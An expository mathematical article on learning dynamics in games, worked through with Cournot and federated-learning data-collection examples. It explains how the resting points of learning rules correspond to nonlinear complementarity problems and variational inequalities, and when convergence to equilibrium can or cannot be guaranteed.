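# Equilibria of learning agents as nonlinear complementarity problems, and when strong monotonicity guarantees convergence

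## Games, learning agents and what convergence means

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its best-known concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a list of choices, one for each decision-maker, from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Real decision-makers seldom calculate an equilibrium in advance, and often lack the information to do so. Instead, they try something, see the result, and adjust. The theory of learning in games studies whether people, firms or programs that adjust in this way end up at a Nash equilibrium, and how long it takes. When each adjusts a quantity that cannot fall below zero, the points where adjustment stops solve a nonlinear complementarity problem, a kind of system of inequalities.

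### Two firms choosing output

Take two firms that make the same good. Firm 1 makes $x_1$ units and firm 2 makes $x_2$, and the more they bring to market together, the lower the price. Say the price is $10 - x_1 - x_2$ and each unit costs 1 to make. Firm 1's profit is then

$$u_1(x) = x_1(10 - x_1 - x_2) - x_1 = x_1(9 - x_1 - x_2),$$

and firm 2's is the same with the labels swapped. The French economist Augustin Cournot published the model in 1838, and it is still a standard test case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses exactly these numbers, and so does *DiffNash* (2026), a paper on computing equilibria with generative models.

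For any fixed $x_2$, firm 1's profit is a downward parabola in $x_1$ that peaks at $(9 - x_2)/2$. Both firms maximize their profit given the other's output only when each makes 3 units, so this is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 9. Each would earn about 10.1 if both made 2.25 units, but either firm could then raise its own profit to about 11.4 by making 3.375, so the firms would need some form of enforcement to keep to this arrangement.

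In general, agent $i$ chooses an action $x_i \ge 0$ and receives a payoff $u_i(x)$, where $x$ is the list of everyone's actions. Write $x_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except $i$. A list $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every action $x_i$ open to it,

$$u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*).$$

The two-firm game is also a concave game, meaning that each agent's payoff is concave in its own action (its graph never bends upward) whatever the others do. Local information is therefore enough for a learner, because if no small change helps an agent, no large change does either. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos note in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games* that, by a 1952 theorem of Gérard Debreu, every concave game has at least one Nash equilibrium if each agent chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set. Bounding output in the two-firm game is harmless, since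 no firm ever profits from making more than 9 units.

Games with a finite number of options also fit the definition if agents can choose among the options at random. An agent's action is then a list of probabilities, and its expected payoff is linear in that list. If agents can't randomise, limiting them to finitely many options can change the set of equilibria. When the two firms can make only whole units, the economics survey reports two further equilibria, at (2, 4) and (4, 2), because an output of 2 earns as much as an output of 3 against a rival making 4 units.

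### Three learning rules

A learning dynamic is a rule that turns the current state of play into the next actions. The agents all act, receive payoffs, update, and repeat.

In **projected gradient play**, each agent moves its action a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff, and stops at zero if the step would go below it:

$$x_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; x_i + \eta\, \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}(x)\right).$$

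Here $\eta > 0$ is the step size. Firm 1's slope is $9 - 2x_1 - x_2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and both firms starting at zero output, each firm's output rises to 0.9, then 1.53, then 1.97, and continues towards 3, closing 30% of the remaining gap each round. Play overshoots or oscillates if the step is too large and converges slowly if it is very small, as Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) observe in *Agentic Markets*, a survey of markets in which programs set prices and place bids.

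Because output cannot go below zero, the rule can come to rest at a point where some slopes are not zero. If firm 1's unit cost were 8 instead of 1, for example, firm 2 would have the market to itself and make 4.5 units, and firm 1's slope at zero output would be $-2.5$. The rule would lower firm 1's output if it could, but that output is already zero, so it stays there.

In **simultaneous best response**, each agent jumps straight to whatever would have been best against the others' last actions:

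$$x_i \leftarrow \arg\max_{z \ge 0}\; u_i(z, x_{-i}).$$

For the two firms, the best response is $(9 - x_j)/2$, where $x_j$ is the rival's output. Starting from zero, the successive outputs are 4.5, 2.25, 3.375, 2.81 and so on, and the error changes sign and halves at each step. With three firms in the same market, the equilibrium output is 2.25 each, but if all three start at 1.5, their outputs alternate between 3 and 1.5 forever. With four or more firms, the swings grow. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (2024) credits the economist Palander with discovering that convergence fails with more than three competitors. Projected gradient play with $\eta = 0.1$ still converges in the three-firm and four-firm markets, so the failure depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

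**Rules with built-in exploration** make an agent keep trying options that currently look worse. In the usual version the agent has a finite menu, keeps an estimate $r_k$ of what each option $k$ pays, and picks option $k$ with probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{r_k/T}}{\sum_l e^{r_l/T}}.$$

This is the logit or softmax formula, and $T$ is the exploration rate. Suppose firm 1 may make 2, 3 or 4 units while its rival makes 3, giving payoffs of 8, 9 and 8. At $T = 1$ the firm picks 3 units about 58% of the time. At $T = 10$ it picks 3 units about 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected by chance. Smooth versions of Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, choose actions this way.

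With exploration, these rules settle at a quantal response equilibrium, where each agent's probabilities satisfy the logit formula given everyone else's. This is not in general a Nash equilibrium, but exploration makes the learning more stable. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, showed that with enough exploration agents reach a unique equilibrium in any game. According to *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021), any positive amount is enough in a family of competitive games, as long as every agent explores. In other games, the amount needed can be large. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, prove fast convergence for a related rule, but acknowledge that it requires too much randomness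 for the resulting equilibrium to approximate a Nash equilibrium.

### What an agent gets to see

Projected gradient play assumes that an agent knows the slope of its own payoff, which is called gradient feedback. Often an agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, known as bandit feedback. Bichler and colleagues regard this as the realistic case for pricing, because a seller sees the profit at the price it charged but not the profit it would have made at other prices.

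An agent can still estimate its slope from payoffs alone. In the method of Bravo and colleagues, the agent flips a coin to get $z = +1$ or $z = -1$, plays $x_i + \delta z$ for some small $\delta$, observes the payoff $u$, and takes $uz/\delta$ as its estimate. This needs only one trial. If the agent instead compared the payoffs of two nearby actions, the other agents might move between the trials, and the comparison would mix the effects of their changes with the effect of its own.

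This estimate is right on average but can be far off each time. Suppose both firms produce 3 units, the rival keeps its output fixed, and $\delta = 0.1$. The true slope is 0, but firm 1 earns 8.99 whether the coin flip raises or lowers its output, so its estimate is either $+89.9$ or $-89.9$. A smaller $\delta$ generally brings the average closer to the true slope, but the mean square of the estimate grows like $1/\delta^2$. Payoff-only learners therefore need small steps and many rounds.

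Neither kind of feedback reveals anything about the other agents' objectives. Bravo and colleagues point out that the agents may not even know they are in a game.

### Actions that converge and averages that converge

"The agents converge to equilibrium" can mean two quite different things. Let $x^t$ be the list of actions in round $t$. Last-iterate convergence means that $x^t$ itself approaches an equilibrium $x^*$. Time-average convergence means only that

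$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x^t \;\to\; x^* \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

Last-iterate convergence implies time-average convergence, but the converse is false. The three firms that swing between 1.5 and 3 units are a counterexample. Each firm's average output is the equilibrium quantity, 2.25 units, but no firm ever produces that amount. Each firm's profit alternates between 6.75 and 0, for an average of 3.375, compared with about 5.06 at equilibrium.

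For decades the standard results were about averages, because they follow from regret bounds. An agent's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned it in hindsight, and a no-regret rule drives the average regret per round to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium if both use no-regret rules. In general games, these rules guarantee only that the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Bravo and colleagues cite examples in that set where agents only ever play options that are strictly worse than some alternative. Low regret also doesn't mean that play settles. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) note in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that convergent, cycling and chaotic systems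 may all do equally well by this measure.

Agents earn their payoffs from what they do, which is one reason to want the actions themselves to converge. A more practical reason is that when a neural network produces an agent's behaviour, averaging two outputs is easy, but it is not clear how to average the networks, as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) remark in *The Harder Path*.

In the same paper, Fiegel and colleagues study two-player zero-sum games in which each player has finitely many options and sees only its own payoffs. They measure distance from equilibrium by how much the players could gain by deviating. For averages, known rules shrink this gap like $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ rounds. For the actual play, they prove that no rule can guarantee better than $T^{-1/4}$ in root mean square. At these rates, cutting the gap tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds for averages and about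 10,000 times as many for the actual play. The limit on the actual play arises because one player's equilibrium mixture can give all the other player's options the same expected payoff. As the first player approaches that mixture, the second player's payoffs carry less information about which option is better.

How fast the last iterate converges compared with the average depends on the feedback. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) shows that the last iterate can match the $T^{-1/2}$ rate if players also see each other's actions. With exact feedback, the last iterate of some learning rules converges faster than the average.

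With persistent noise, convergence has to mean something weaker still. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a two-player game in which plain gradient play goes straight to the equilibrium when there is no noise. Under random shocks of size $\sigma$ that never die away, play no longer converges but hovers around the equilibrium, at a mean squared distance that tends to $\sigma^2$.

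### Why no rule works in every game

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no learning rule in a very broad class converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. A dynamic is uncoupled if each agent's adjustment may depend on everyone's current actions and on its own payoff function, but not on anyone else's payoff function. The three rules above are all uncoupled. The theorem applies to smooth, deterministic, continuous-time uncoupled dynamics that react only to current play, and it requires the equilibrium to be stable in the usual linear sense.

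The argument uses a game in which two agents each choose a point in a disc. Near the centre, each agent's ideal point is twice the other's position, and its payoff is minus the squared distance from that ideal. The only equilibrium has both at the centre. Suppose some uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game. It must then converge in a second game, where agent 1's payoff is the same but agent 2's ideal point is always $y$. The equilibrium there has agent 1 at $2y$, so while agent 2 is at $y$, the rule must keep agent 1 at $2y$ and return it there if it strays. Agent 1's rule doesn't use agent 2's payoff, so it must do the same in the original game. Each agent therefore moves toward twice the other's position, and they drive each other away from the centre.

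Along a single line through the centre, the two velocities are approximately $a(x_1 - 2x_2)$ and $b(x_2 - 2x_1)$, with $a$ and $b$ both negative. The determinant of this system is $ab - 4ab = -3ab$, which is negative, so there is a direction in which play runs away from the equilibrium. (Hart and Mas-Colell need the disc because on a bounded line segment the ideal points would have to cross again further out and create extra equilibria.)

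This example has concave payoffs and exactly one equilibrium, yet every rule in the class fails to converge, so concavity alone does not guarantee convergence.

Later work has loosened the theorem's assumptions, with mixed results. In their 2006 sequel, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium (one without randomising) wherever one exists. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) give agents extra internal variables, such as forecasts. For any isolated equilibrium in which every agent randomises over all its options, they find a rule that reaches it from nearby. However, they also construct pairs of games, each with such an equilibrium, for which no single rule can learn both equilibria.

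Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) prove in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* that, in games with $n$ agents and two options each, any uncoupled dynamic, including random search, needs a number of rounds exponential in $n$ to guarantee even an approximate equilibrium.

Convergence can fail even when a player's dynamic may depend on the other players' payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) gives a game in which no dynamic, coupled or uncoupled, converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria in a certain strong, uniform sense. That game has a loop of equilibria that exists only because of a numerical coincidence in its payoffs. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) that convergent dynamics do exist for ordinary games. A trivial one moves straight towards a fixed equilibrium, but computing a single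 step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that no dynamic with easily computed steps converges in every game unless finding Nash equilibria is easy. Few computer scientists believe it is easy, but the conjecture remains open.

So a guarantee has to come from the structure of the game. Hart and Mas-Colell list families of games where uncoupled rules do succeed, including two-person zero-sum games and two-person potential games. In a potential game, the agents in effect climb one common function. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that these rules succeed because knowing that a game belongs to such a family gives each agent information about the other. In a zero-sum game, for example, an agent who knows its own payoff also knows its opponent's. Strong monotonicity, a condition on how the agents' incentives change as all their actions change, is another such structure.

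For any particular game, we need to know where a learning rule can come to rest, given that some agents may be stuck at zero. We also need to know whether the agents get there, from which starting points and how fast. In the three-firm market, the equilibrium is easy to find, but the firms may never reach it.

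## How the resting points of learning become a complementarity problem

Projected gradient play can come to rest in two ways, depending on whether an agent's action is positive or zero. The high-cost firm in the earlier example rested at zero output even though its payoff slope was negative. The complementarity problem covers both cases with a single condition.

### The condition for one agent

It helps to flip the sign of the slopes. The game map $F$ has one entry per agent:

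$$F_i(x) = -\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

If $F_i(x)$ is positive, agent $i$ would gain by lowering its action, and if it is negative, the agent would gain by raising it. (Many papers, including the survey by Bichler and colleagues, use $F$ for the slopes themselves, which reverses the inequalities below.)

An agent with a positive action can move either way, so it rests only if $F_i(x) = 0$. An agent at zero can only move up, so it rests if moving up doesn't pay, which means $F_i(x) \ge 0$. In both cases $x_i$ and $F_i(x)$ are non-negative and at least one of them is zero, so their product is zero. Conversely, if both are non-negative and their product is zero, then a positive $x_i$ forces $F_i(x) = 0$, and a zero $x_i$ leaves $F_i(x) \ge 0$. For all agents together, the problem is to find $x$ such that

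$$x \ge 0, \qquad F(x) \ge 0, \qquad x_i F_i(x) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

This is the nonlinear complementarity problem, or NCP. Richard Cottle posed it in his doctoral thesis at Berkeley in 1964. When $F(x) = Mx - a$ for a matrix $M$ and a vector $a$, the NCP is a linear complementarity problem, or LCP. The market with two identical firms is an LCP, because $F_1(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - 9$ and $F_2(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 - 9$.

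The problem does not specify which agents are active (have positive actions). With two firms there are four possible cases, and each determines the outputs, because an active firm needs $F_i = 0$ and an inactive one has $x_i = 0$.

| Active firms | Outputs | $F$ | Solves the NCP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (−9, −9) | No, both firms would gain by producing |
| Firm 1 | (4.5, 0) | (0, −4.5) | No, firm 2 would gain by producing |
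| Firm 2 | (0, 4.5) | (−4.5, 0) | No, firm 1 would gain by producing |
| Both | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | Yes |

All four rows satisfy $x_iF_i(x) = 0$, but only the solution also satisfies $F(x) \ge 0$. With $n$ agents there are $2^n$ possible active sets.

### From resting point to equilibrium

Projected gradient play rests at $x$ if $x_i = \max(0,\, x_i - \eta F_i(x))$ for every agent. If $x_i > 0$, the maximum must be its second term, so $x_i = x_i - \eta F_i(x)$ and $F_i(x) = 0$. If $x_i = 0$, the equation becomes $0 = \max(0, -\eta F_i(x))$, which holds exactly when $F_i(x) \ge 0$. So every resting point solves the NCP, and the same steps in reverse show that every solution of the NCP is a resting point.

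The resting points do not depend on the step size $\eta$, but $\eta$ affects whether play reaches one. With $\eta = 1$, the only resting point is still (3, 3), but if the two identical firms start at zero output, both jump to 9 units, then back to 0, and repeat this forever.

In a concave game, the solutions of the NCP are also exactly the Nash equilibria. To see why, fix everyone's actions except agent $i$'s. A concave function never rises above its tangent line, so for any alternative action $z \ge 0$,

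$$u_i(z, x_{-i}) \le u_i(x) - F_i(x)\,(z - x_i).$$

If $x_i > 0$, then $F_i(x) = 0$ and the last term vanishes. If $x_i = 0$, the last term is $-F_i(x)z$, which is zero or negative. Either way, agent $i$ can't do better than $x_i$.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with differentiable payoffs solves the NCP, even if the payoffs aren't concave. At an equilibrium, each agent's action maximizes its own payoff given the others' actions, so the payoff's slope in that action is zero if the action is positive, and zero or negative if the action is zero. Concavity only rules out solutions that aren't equilibria.

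### Two agents collecting data

Federated learning is a good running example because its $F$ is not linear. Several parties, such as hospitals, train one shared model without sharing their raw data. Each party pays for the data it collects, while everyone benefits from the better model. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) defines an agent's basic payoff as the accuracy it gets from everyone's contributions minus the cost of its own contribution, and assumes that accuracy is concave in the contributions.

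Take two agents that collect $x_1$ and $x_2$ units of data. The other agent's data is half as useful to each agent as its own, so agent $i$ has $1 + x_i + x_j/2$ effective units, where the 1 stands for data it already has. The model's error is one over the square root of that number. Collecting data costs $l_i x_i + x_i^2/4$, where $l_i \ge 0$ is the cost of a first small unit. The payoff is

$$u_i(x) = -\left(1 + x_i + \tfrac{1}{2}x_j\right)^{-1/2} - l_i x_i - \tfrac{1}{4}x_i^2.$$

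The marginal cost is $l_i + x_i/2$ and the marginal benefit is $\tfrac12(1 + x_i + x_j/2)^{-3/2}$, so

$$F_1(x) = l_1 + \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac12\left(1 + x_1 + \frac{x_2}{2}\right)^{-3/2}, \qquad F_2(x) = l_2 + \frac{x_2}{2} - \frac12\left(1 + x_2 + \frac{x_1}{2}\right)^{-3/2}.$$

$F_i$ rises with $x_i$, so agent $i$'s payoff is concave in $x_i$ and the NCP's solutions are the Nash equilibria. $F_i$ also rises with $x_j$, so the more data one agent collects, the less incentive the other has to collect.

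One agent's data can therefore lead the other to collect none. Let $l_1 = 0.022$ and $l_2 = 0.4$. At $x = (0.5, 0)$, $F_1$ is zero to three decimal places and $F_2$ is about 0.04, so this is an equilibrium up to rounding. Agent 2 would collect about 0.085 units on its own, but with agent 1's data, even a first unit is not worth its cost.

*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) studies a game of the same type with any number of clients. Each client chooses a dataset size between a minimum and a maximum, $F_i$ is the derivative of its cost minus its payoff, and clients adjust their sizes by projected gradient steps while the shared model trains. The paper's example functions are simpler than the ones above. The payoff is a weighted sum of everyone's data, and the cost is proportional to a client's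 own data, so $F_i$ is constant. Each client then goes to its maximum or minimum whatever the others do, or is indifferent if the constant is zero. For clients to respond to each other, the cost or payoff needs some curvature.

### Budgets, probabilities and shared limits

Agents often face restrictions besides non-negativity. An agent that randomises chooses probabilities that must sum to one, and an investor may have a fixed budget. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky, 2026) analyses a game in which investors divide fixed budgets among projects. An investor who puts $x$ into a project receives $ax/(b + X)$, where $X$ is everyone's total investment in it and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants of the project, so the investor's return falls as others invest more.

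An investor can no longer raise one investment without lowering another, so marginal payoffs needn't be zero. What matters is whether moving money helps. If a project in use had a lower marginal payoff than some other project, the investor would gain by moving a little money across. At an equilibrium, each investor therefore has a number $c$ such that every project it uses has marginal payoff exactly $c$, and every other project has marginal payoff at most $c$. With $r$ for the budget and $k$ for the project, this is again a complementarity condition:

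$$x_k \ge 0, \qquad F_k(x) + c \ge 0, \qquad x_k\,(F_k(x) + c) = 0, \qquad \sum_k x_k = r.$$

The number $c$ is the investor's marginal value of budget, and it adds one unknown to match the extra equation.

Suppose two investors can each split a budget of 0.5 between two projects, one with $a = 4$ and the other with $a = 1$, both with $b = 1$. If both put everything into the better project, its marginal payoff to each is 1.5, while the other project's is 1, so this is an equilibrium with $c = 1.5$. The two investors put money into the weaker project only once each budget exceeds about 0.87. A lone investor would do so only once its budget passed 1, because nobody else would dilute its returns on the better project.

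For an agent choosing among options at random, $r = 1$ and $c$ is its expected payoff. The condition then means that every option the agent plays with positive probability earns $c$ and no option earns more.

The **variational inequality** covers all these cases at once. Let $X$ be the set of allowed lists of actions, assumed closed and convex. The problem is to find $x$ in $X$ such that

$$F(x) \cdot (y - x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y \text{ in } X.$$

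When each agent has its own separate set of allowed actions, we can choose a $y$ that differs from $x$ in only one agent's action. The inequality then means that no small allowed change in that action raises the agent's payoff to first order.

If $X$ is the set of all non-negative lists, this condition is equivalent to the NCP. Taking $y$ equal to $x$ with one unit added to agent $i$'s action gives $F_i(x) \ge 0$. Taking $y = 0$ gives $F(x)\cdot x \le 0$, and taking $y = 2x$ gives $F(x)\cdot x \ge 0$, so the products $x_iF_i(x)$ sum to zero. None of them is negative, so each is zero. Conversely, if $x$ solves the NCP, then $F(x)\cdot x = 0$ and $F(x)\cdot y \ge 0$ for any non-negative $y$. Karamardian proved a general version of this equivalence in 1971, for sets that contain every non-negative multiple of their members, as the set of non-negative lists does.

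The fixed-point result also holds on a general set, where projected gradient play takes a step and then moves to the nearest point of $X$, written $\Pi_X$. A point $p$ of $X$ is the nearest one to $z$ exactly when $(z - p)\cdot(y - p) \le 0$ for every $y$ in $X$. In the sign convention used here, Sonin and colleagues put $z = x - \eta F(x)$ and $p = x$. The condition becomes $-\eta F(x)\cdot(y - x) \le 0$, and dividing by $-\eta$ gives the variational inequality $F(x)\cdot(y - x) \ge 0$. So $x = \Pi_X(x - \eta F(x))$ holds for one positive step size exactly when it holds for all of them.

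This also gives a short proof that equilibria exist. If $X$ is bounded and $F$ is continuous, the function $x \mapsto \Pi_X(x - \eta F(x))$ maps $X$ continuously into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. In the data-collection game the allowed actions are unbounded, but $F_i$ is positive whenever $x_i \ge 1$, so no agent wants to collect more than one unit. Limiting each agent to one unit therefore leaves the equilibria unchanged and makes $X$ bounded, so the game has an equilibrium.

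For computation, people often use the **mixed complementarity problem**, which gives each unknown $z_i$ a lower bound and an upper bound. *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl* (Fridovich-Keil, 2026), a paper on solver software, defines $z$ as a solution if each $F_i(z)$ is zero when $z_i$ lies strictly between its bounds, at least zero when $z_i$ is at its lower bound, and at most zero when $z_i$ is at its upper bound. The NCP is the case where every unknown has bounds 0 and infinity. An unknown with no bounds, like the investor's $c$, must satisfy the equation $F_i(z) = 0$. If each of the two identical firms could make at most 2 units, both would make 2, with $F_i = -3$.

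Shared limits are more complicated because the actions open to one agent depend on what the others do. In Fridovich-Keil's example, two cars changing lanes each plan their own path but must keep a minimum distance apart. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its action within the shared limits, given the others' actions.

Suppose a quota limits the two identical firms' total output to 4. When they use the whole quota, firm 1's slope is $5 - x_1$, which is positive, so the firm wants to make more but can't. The same is true of firm 2. Every split of the 4 units is therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium, including the one where firm 2 makes everything.

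The usual way to turn this into a complementarity problem is to add one unknown $\lambda \ge 0$ for the quota, which acts as a price both firms pay per unit. Each firm then satisfies $F_i(x) + \lambda \ge 0$, with equality if it produces, and $\lambda$ is zero unless the quota binds. In the only solution, the firms split the quota evenly and $\lambda = 3$. Fridovich-Keil's formulation also gives agents a common price for each shared limit, so it can miss equilibria in which agents face different prices for the same limit.

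Games with two players and finitely many options need no extra unknowns at all. In the early 1960s Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson showed that finding an equilibrium of such a game is an LCP. Let $A$ and $B$ hold the two players' payoffs, with every entry positive (adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change the game). Let $p$ and $q$ be the players' probabilities, and let $v$ and $w$ be the best expected payoffs available to players 1 and 2. Divide $q$ by $v$ to get $y$, and $p$ by $w$ to get $x$. Every option of player 1 then earns at most 1 against $y$, and exactly 1 if the player uses it:

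$$x \ge 0, \quad 1 - (Ay)_i \ge 0, \quad x_i\left(1 - (Ay)_i\right) = 0,$$

and likewise for player 2 with $y$ and $1 - (B^\top x)_j$. These conditions are linear in the unknowns apart from the products. To recover the probabilities, rescale $x$ and $y$ so that each sums to one. The list of all zeros also solves the LCP and has to be thrown out, since it can't be rescaled. With three or more players, an option's expected payoff multiplies the other players' probabilities together, and the problem is no longer linear.

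### Learning rules that rest somewhere else

Not every learning rule rests exactly where the NCP holds. Replicator dynamics, which come from evolutionary biology, make an option's probability grow at a rate equal to its payoff minus the agent's average payoff. The equivalent for quantities is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i F_i(x).$$

This process is at rest whenever $x_iF_i(x) = 0$ for every agent, even if some $F_i$ is negative. All four rows of the two-firm table are therefore resting points. At (4.5, 0), firm 2 would gain by producing, but its growth is proportional to its current output, which is zero. In a game with finitely many options, any situation in which every agent plays one option with certainty is a resting point, however bad those options are.

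These extra points cause trouble when an agent starts at exactly zero, or so close to zero that growth takes a very long time. If every $x_i$ starts positive and play converges, it must converge to a solution of the NCP, because the rule makes $x_i$ grow near any point with $x_i = 0$ and $F_i < 0$.

Exploration moves the resting points themselves. Smooth Q-learning, for example, rests at a quantal response equilibrium. As *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* recounts, this is exactly a Nash equilibrium of an altered game, in which each agent's payoff includes a bonus for randomness:

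$$u_i^T(x) = u_i(x) - T\sum_k x_{ik}\ln x_{ik}.$$

$x_{ik}$ is the probability that agent $i$ gives to option $k$, $r_k$ is the expected payoff of that option, and $T$ is the exploration rate. The option's marginal payoff in the altered game is $r_k - T(\ln x_{ik} + 1)$, which goes to infinity as $x_{ik}$ goes to zero. So every option has positive probability at equilibrium, and the complementarity condition reduces to the equation $r_k - T(\ln x_{ik} + 1) = c$, with the same $c$ for every option. Solving for $x_{ik}$ gives a probability proportional to $e^{r_k/T}$, which is the logit formula.

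So the resting points still solve a complementarity problem, but for the altered game. If each of the two identical firms can make 2, 3 or 4 units, both making 3 is a Nash equilibrium. We worked out the logit probabilities earlier for a firm whose rival always makes 3. If both firms use those probabilities, they form a quantal response equilibrium, because a firm's expected payoff depends only on its rival's average output, which is still 3. The average stays at 3 only because 2 and 4 units are equally good against a rival that always makes 3.

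### Payoffs that are not concave

If payoffs are not concave, agents may be at rest at a point that is not an equilibrium. Papageorgiou, Harwood and Trespalacios (2022) give a simple example in *Pooling problems under perfect and imperfect competition*, a study of firms that blend raw materials in shared tanks. Two players each choose any real number, and player $j$'s payoff is $-x_j^2$ times the other player's number. The slope of each player's payoff in its own number is zero whenever $x_1x_2 = 0$. But at $(0, -1)$, player 1's payoff is $x_1^2$, so moving in either direction raises it. An equilibrium also requires both numbers to be at least zero.

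Requiring non-negative actions removes the false solutions in this particular game, but shifting the variables brings them back. Let the actions be $y_j \ge 0$ and set $x_j = y_j - 1$. At $y = (1, 0)$ we have $F = (0, 0)$, so the NCP holds exactly. Player 1's payoff is $(y_1 - 1)^2$, which is zero at its current action and grows without limit as $y_1$ rises. Projected gradient play that started at this point would stay there, but a small change in player 1's action would make it move away.

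In this example, the false solutions fail a second-derivative test because player 1's payoff curves upward. In general, passing that test shows only that an agent is at a local peak, and there may be a higher one further away.

Yes-or-no decisions cause a worse failure. A common trick replaces such a decision with a continuous variable and the constraint $x(1 - x) = 0$, which allows only 0 and 1, and then applies the usual first-order conditions. The constraint brings a multiplier that may take any value, so at 0 or 1 some value always offsets the slope of the agent's objective. Every feasible combination of decisions therefore satisfies the conditions, even if some agent would prefer to change its decision. Papageorgiou and colleagues compare a complementarity method with one that directly minimises how much the players could gain by deviating. The direct method can prove that a market has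 no equilibrium, while the complementarity method failed to detect that none existed.

The same difficulty arises in data collection if agents care only about reaching a target. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), an agent values meeting its own learning objective and pays for each sample, so its payoff may not be concave. The paper gives a three-agent example with no pure equilibrium. There is always an equilibrium in which agents randomise how much they collect, but a learner that adjusts a single quantity can't represent it.

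Concavity is sufficient, though, and not strictly necessary. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, study agents acting in an environment whose state changes in response to them. An agent chooses a policy, meaning a probability for each action in each state, and its payoff is generally not concave in that policy, even when it is alone. The paper proves a weaker property that does the same job. Whatever an agent could gain by any change of policy is at most a constant times the largest gain that its current slopes predict:

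$$u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - u_i(x) \;\le\; C \max_{z}\; \big({-F_i(x)}\big)\cdot(z - x_i).$$

At a resting point of projected gradient play, the right-hand side is zero, so no agent can gain by changing its policy, and the resting points are again exactly the Nash equilibria. The result requires every state to occur with positive probability whatever the agents do. The constant $C$ grows when some states are hard to reach, and a policy that is nearly at rest may then still be far from equilibrium.

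## Why there is usually no formula for the equilibrium, and how it is computed

With two identical firms, one line of algebra gives the equilibrium, because the slopes are linear and both firms obviously produce. Most games lack at least one of these properties. If $F$ is nonlinear, the equilibrium equations may have no closed-form solution, and if agents differ, it may not be clear in advance which of them will end up at zero.

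### Nonlinear incentives and unknown active sets

In the data-collection game, suppose that neither agent pays anything for its first small unit, so $l = (0, 0)$. Neither agent can rest at zero, because a first unit always brings some benefit. The two must also collect the same amount. If one collected more, it would have the higher marginal cost and the lower marginal benefit, so cost and benefit could not balance for both. Setting $x_1 = x_2 = x$ in $F_1 = 0$ gives

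$$x = (1 + 1.5x)^{-3/2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x^2(1 + 1.5x)^3 = 1.$$

This is a fifth-degree equation. Such equations have no general formula using only arithmetic and roots, and this one can't be solved that way. (With $w = 3x$ it becomes $w^2(w+2)^3 = 72$, whose Galois group is the full symmetric group on five elements.) Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the curve with its tangent line, easily computes the answer. Starting at 0, it gives 0.308, 0.446, 0.4569 and 0.4570, so each agent collects about 0.457 units.

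Now let $l = (0, 0.4)$. Assuming that both agents collect data means solving $F_1 = F_2 = 0$, and the result is about $(0.538, -0.054)$, a negative amount of data for agent 2. The actual equilibrium is about $(0.529, 0)$. Agent 1's amount solves $x^2(1+x)^3 = 1$, another fifth-degree equation, and agent 2 stays at zero because

$$F_2 = 0.4 - \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac{0.529}{2}\right)^{-3/2} \approx 0.4 - 0.352 = 0.048 > 0.$$

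Agent 2 stops collecting once agent 1 collects more than about 0.32. Trying all $2^n$ active sets, as we did for the two firms, quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents $n$ grows.

The data-collection game has only one equilibrium. Rébillé and Richefort (2015), in *Networks of Many Public Goods with Non-Linear Best Replies*, study agents who contribute to shared goods with concave benefits and convex costs, and they also write the equilibrium as an NCP. They prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if each agent would contribute something on its own, no agent is connected to more than two goods, and the weights an agent puts on the others' contributions to a good add up to less than one. The data-collection game is a case with one shared good, and the only such weight is one half, so the last condition holds. With three agents who each value the others' data at half, the weights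 would add up to exactly one, and the theorem would not apply.

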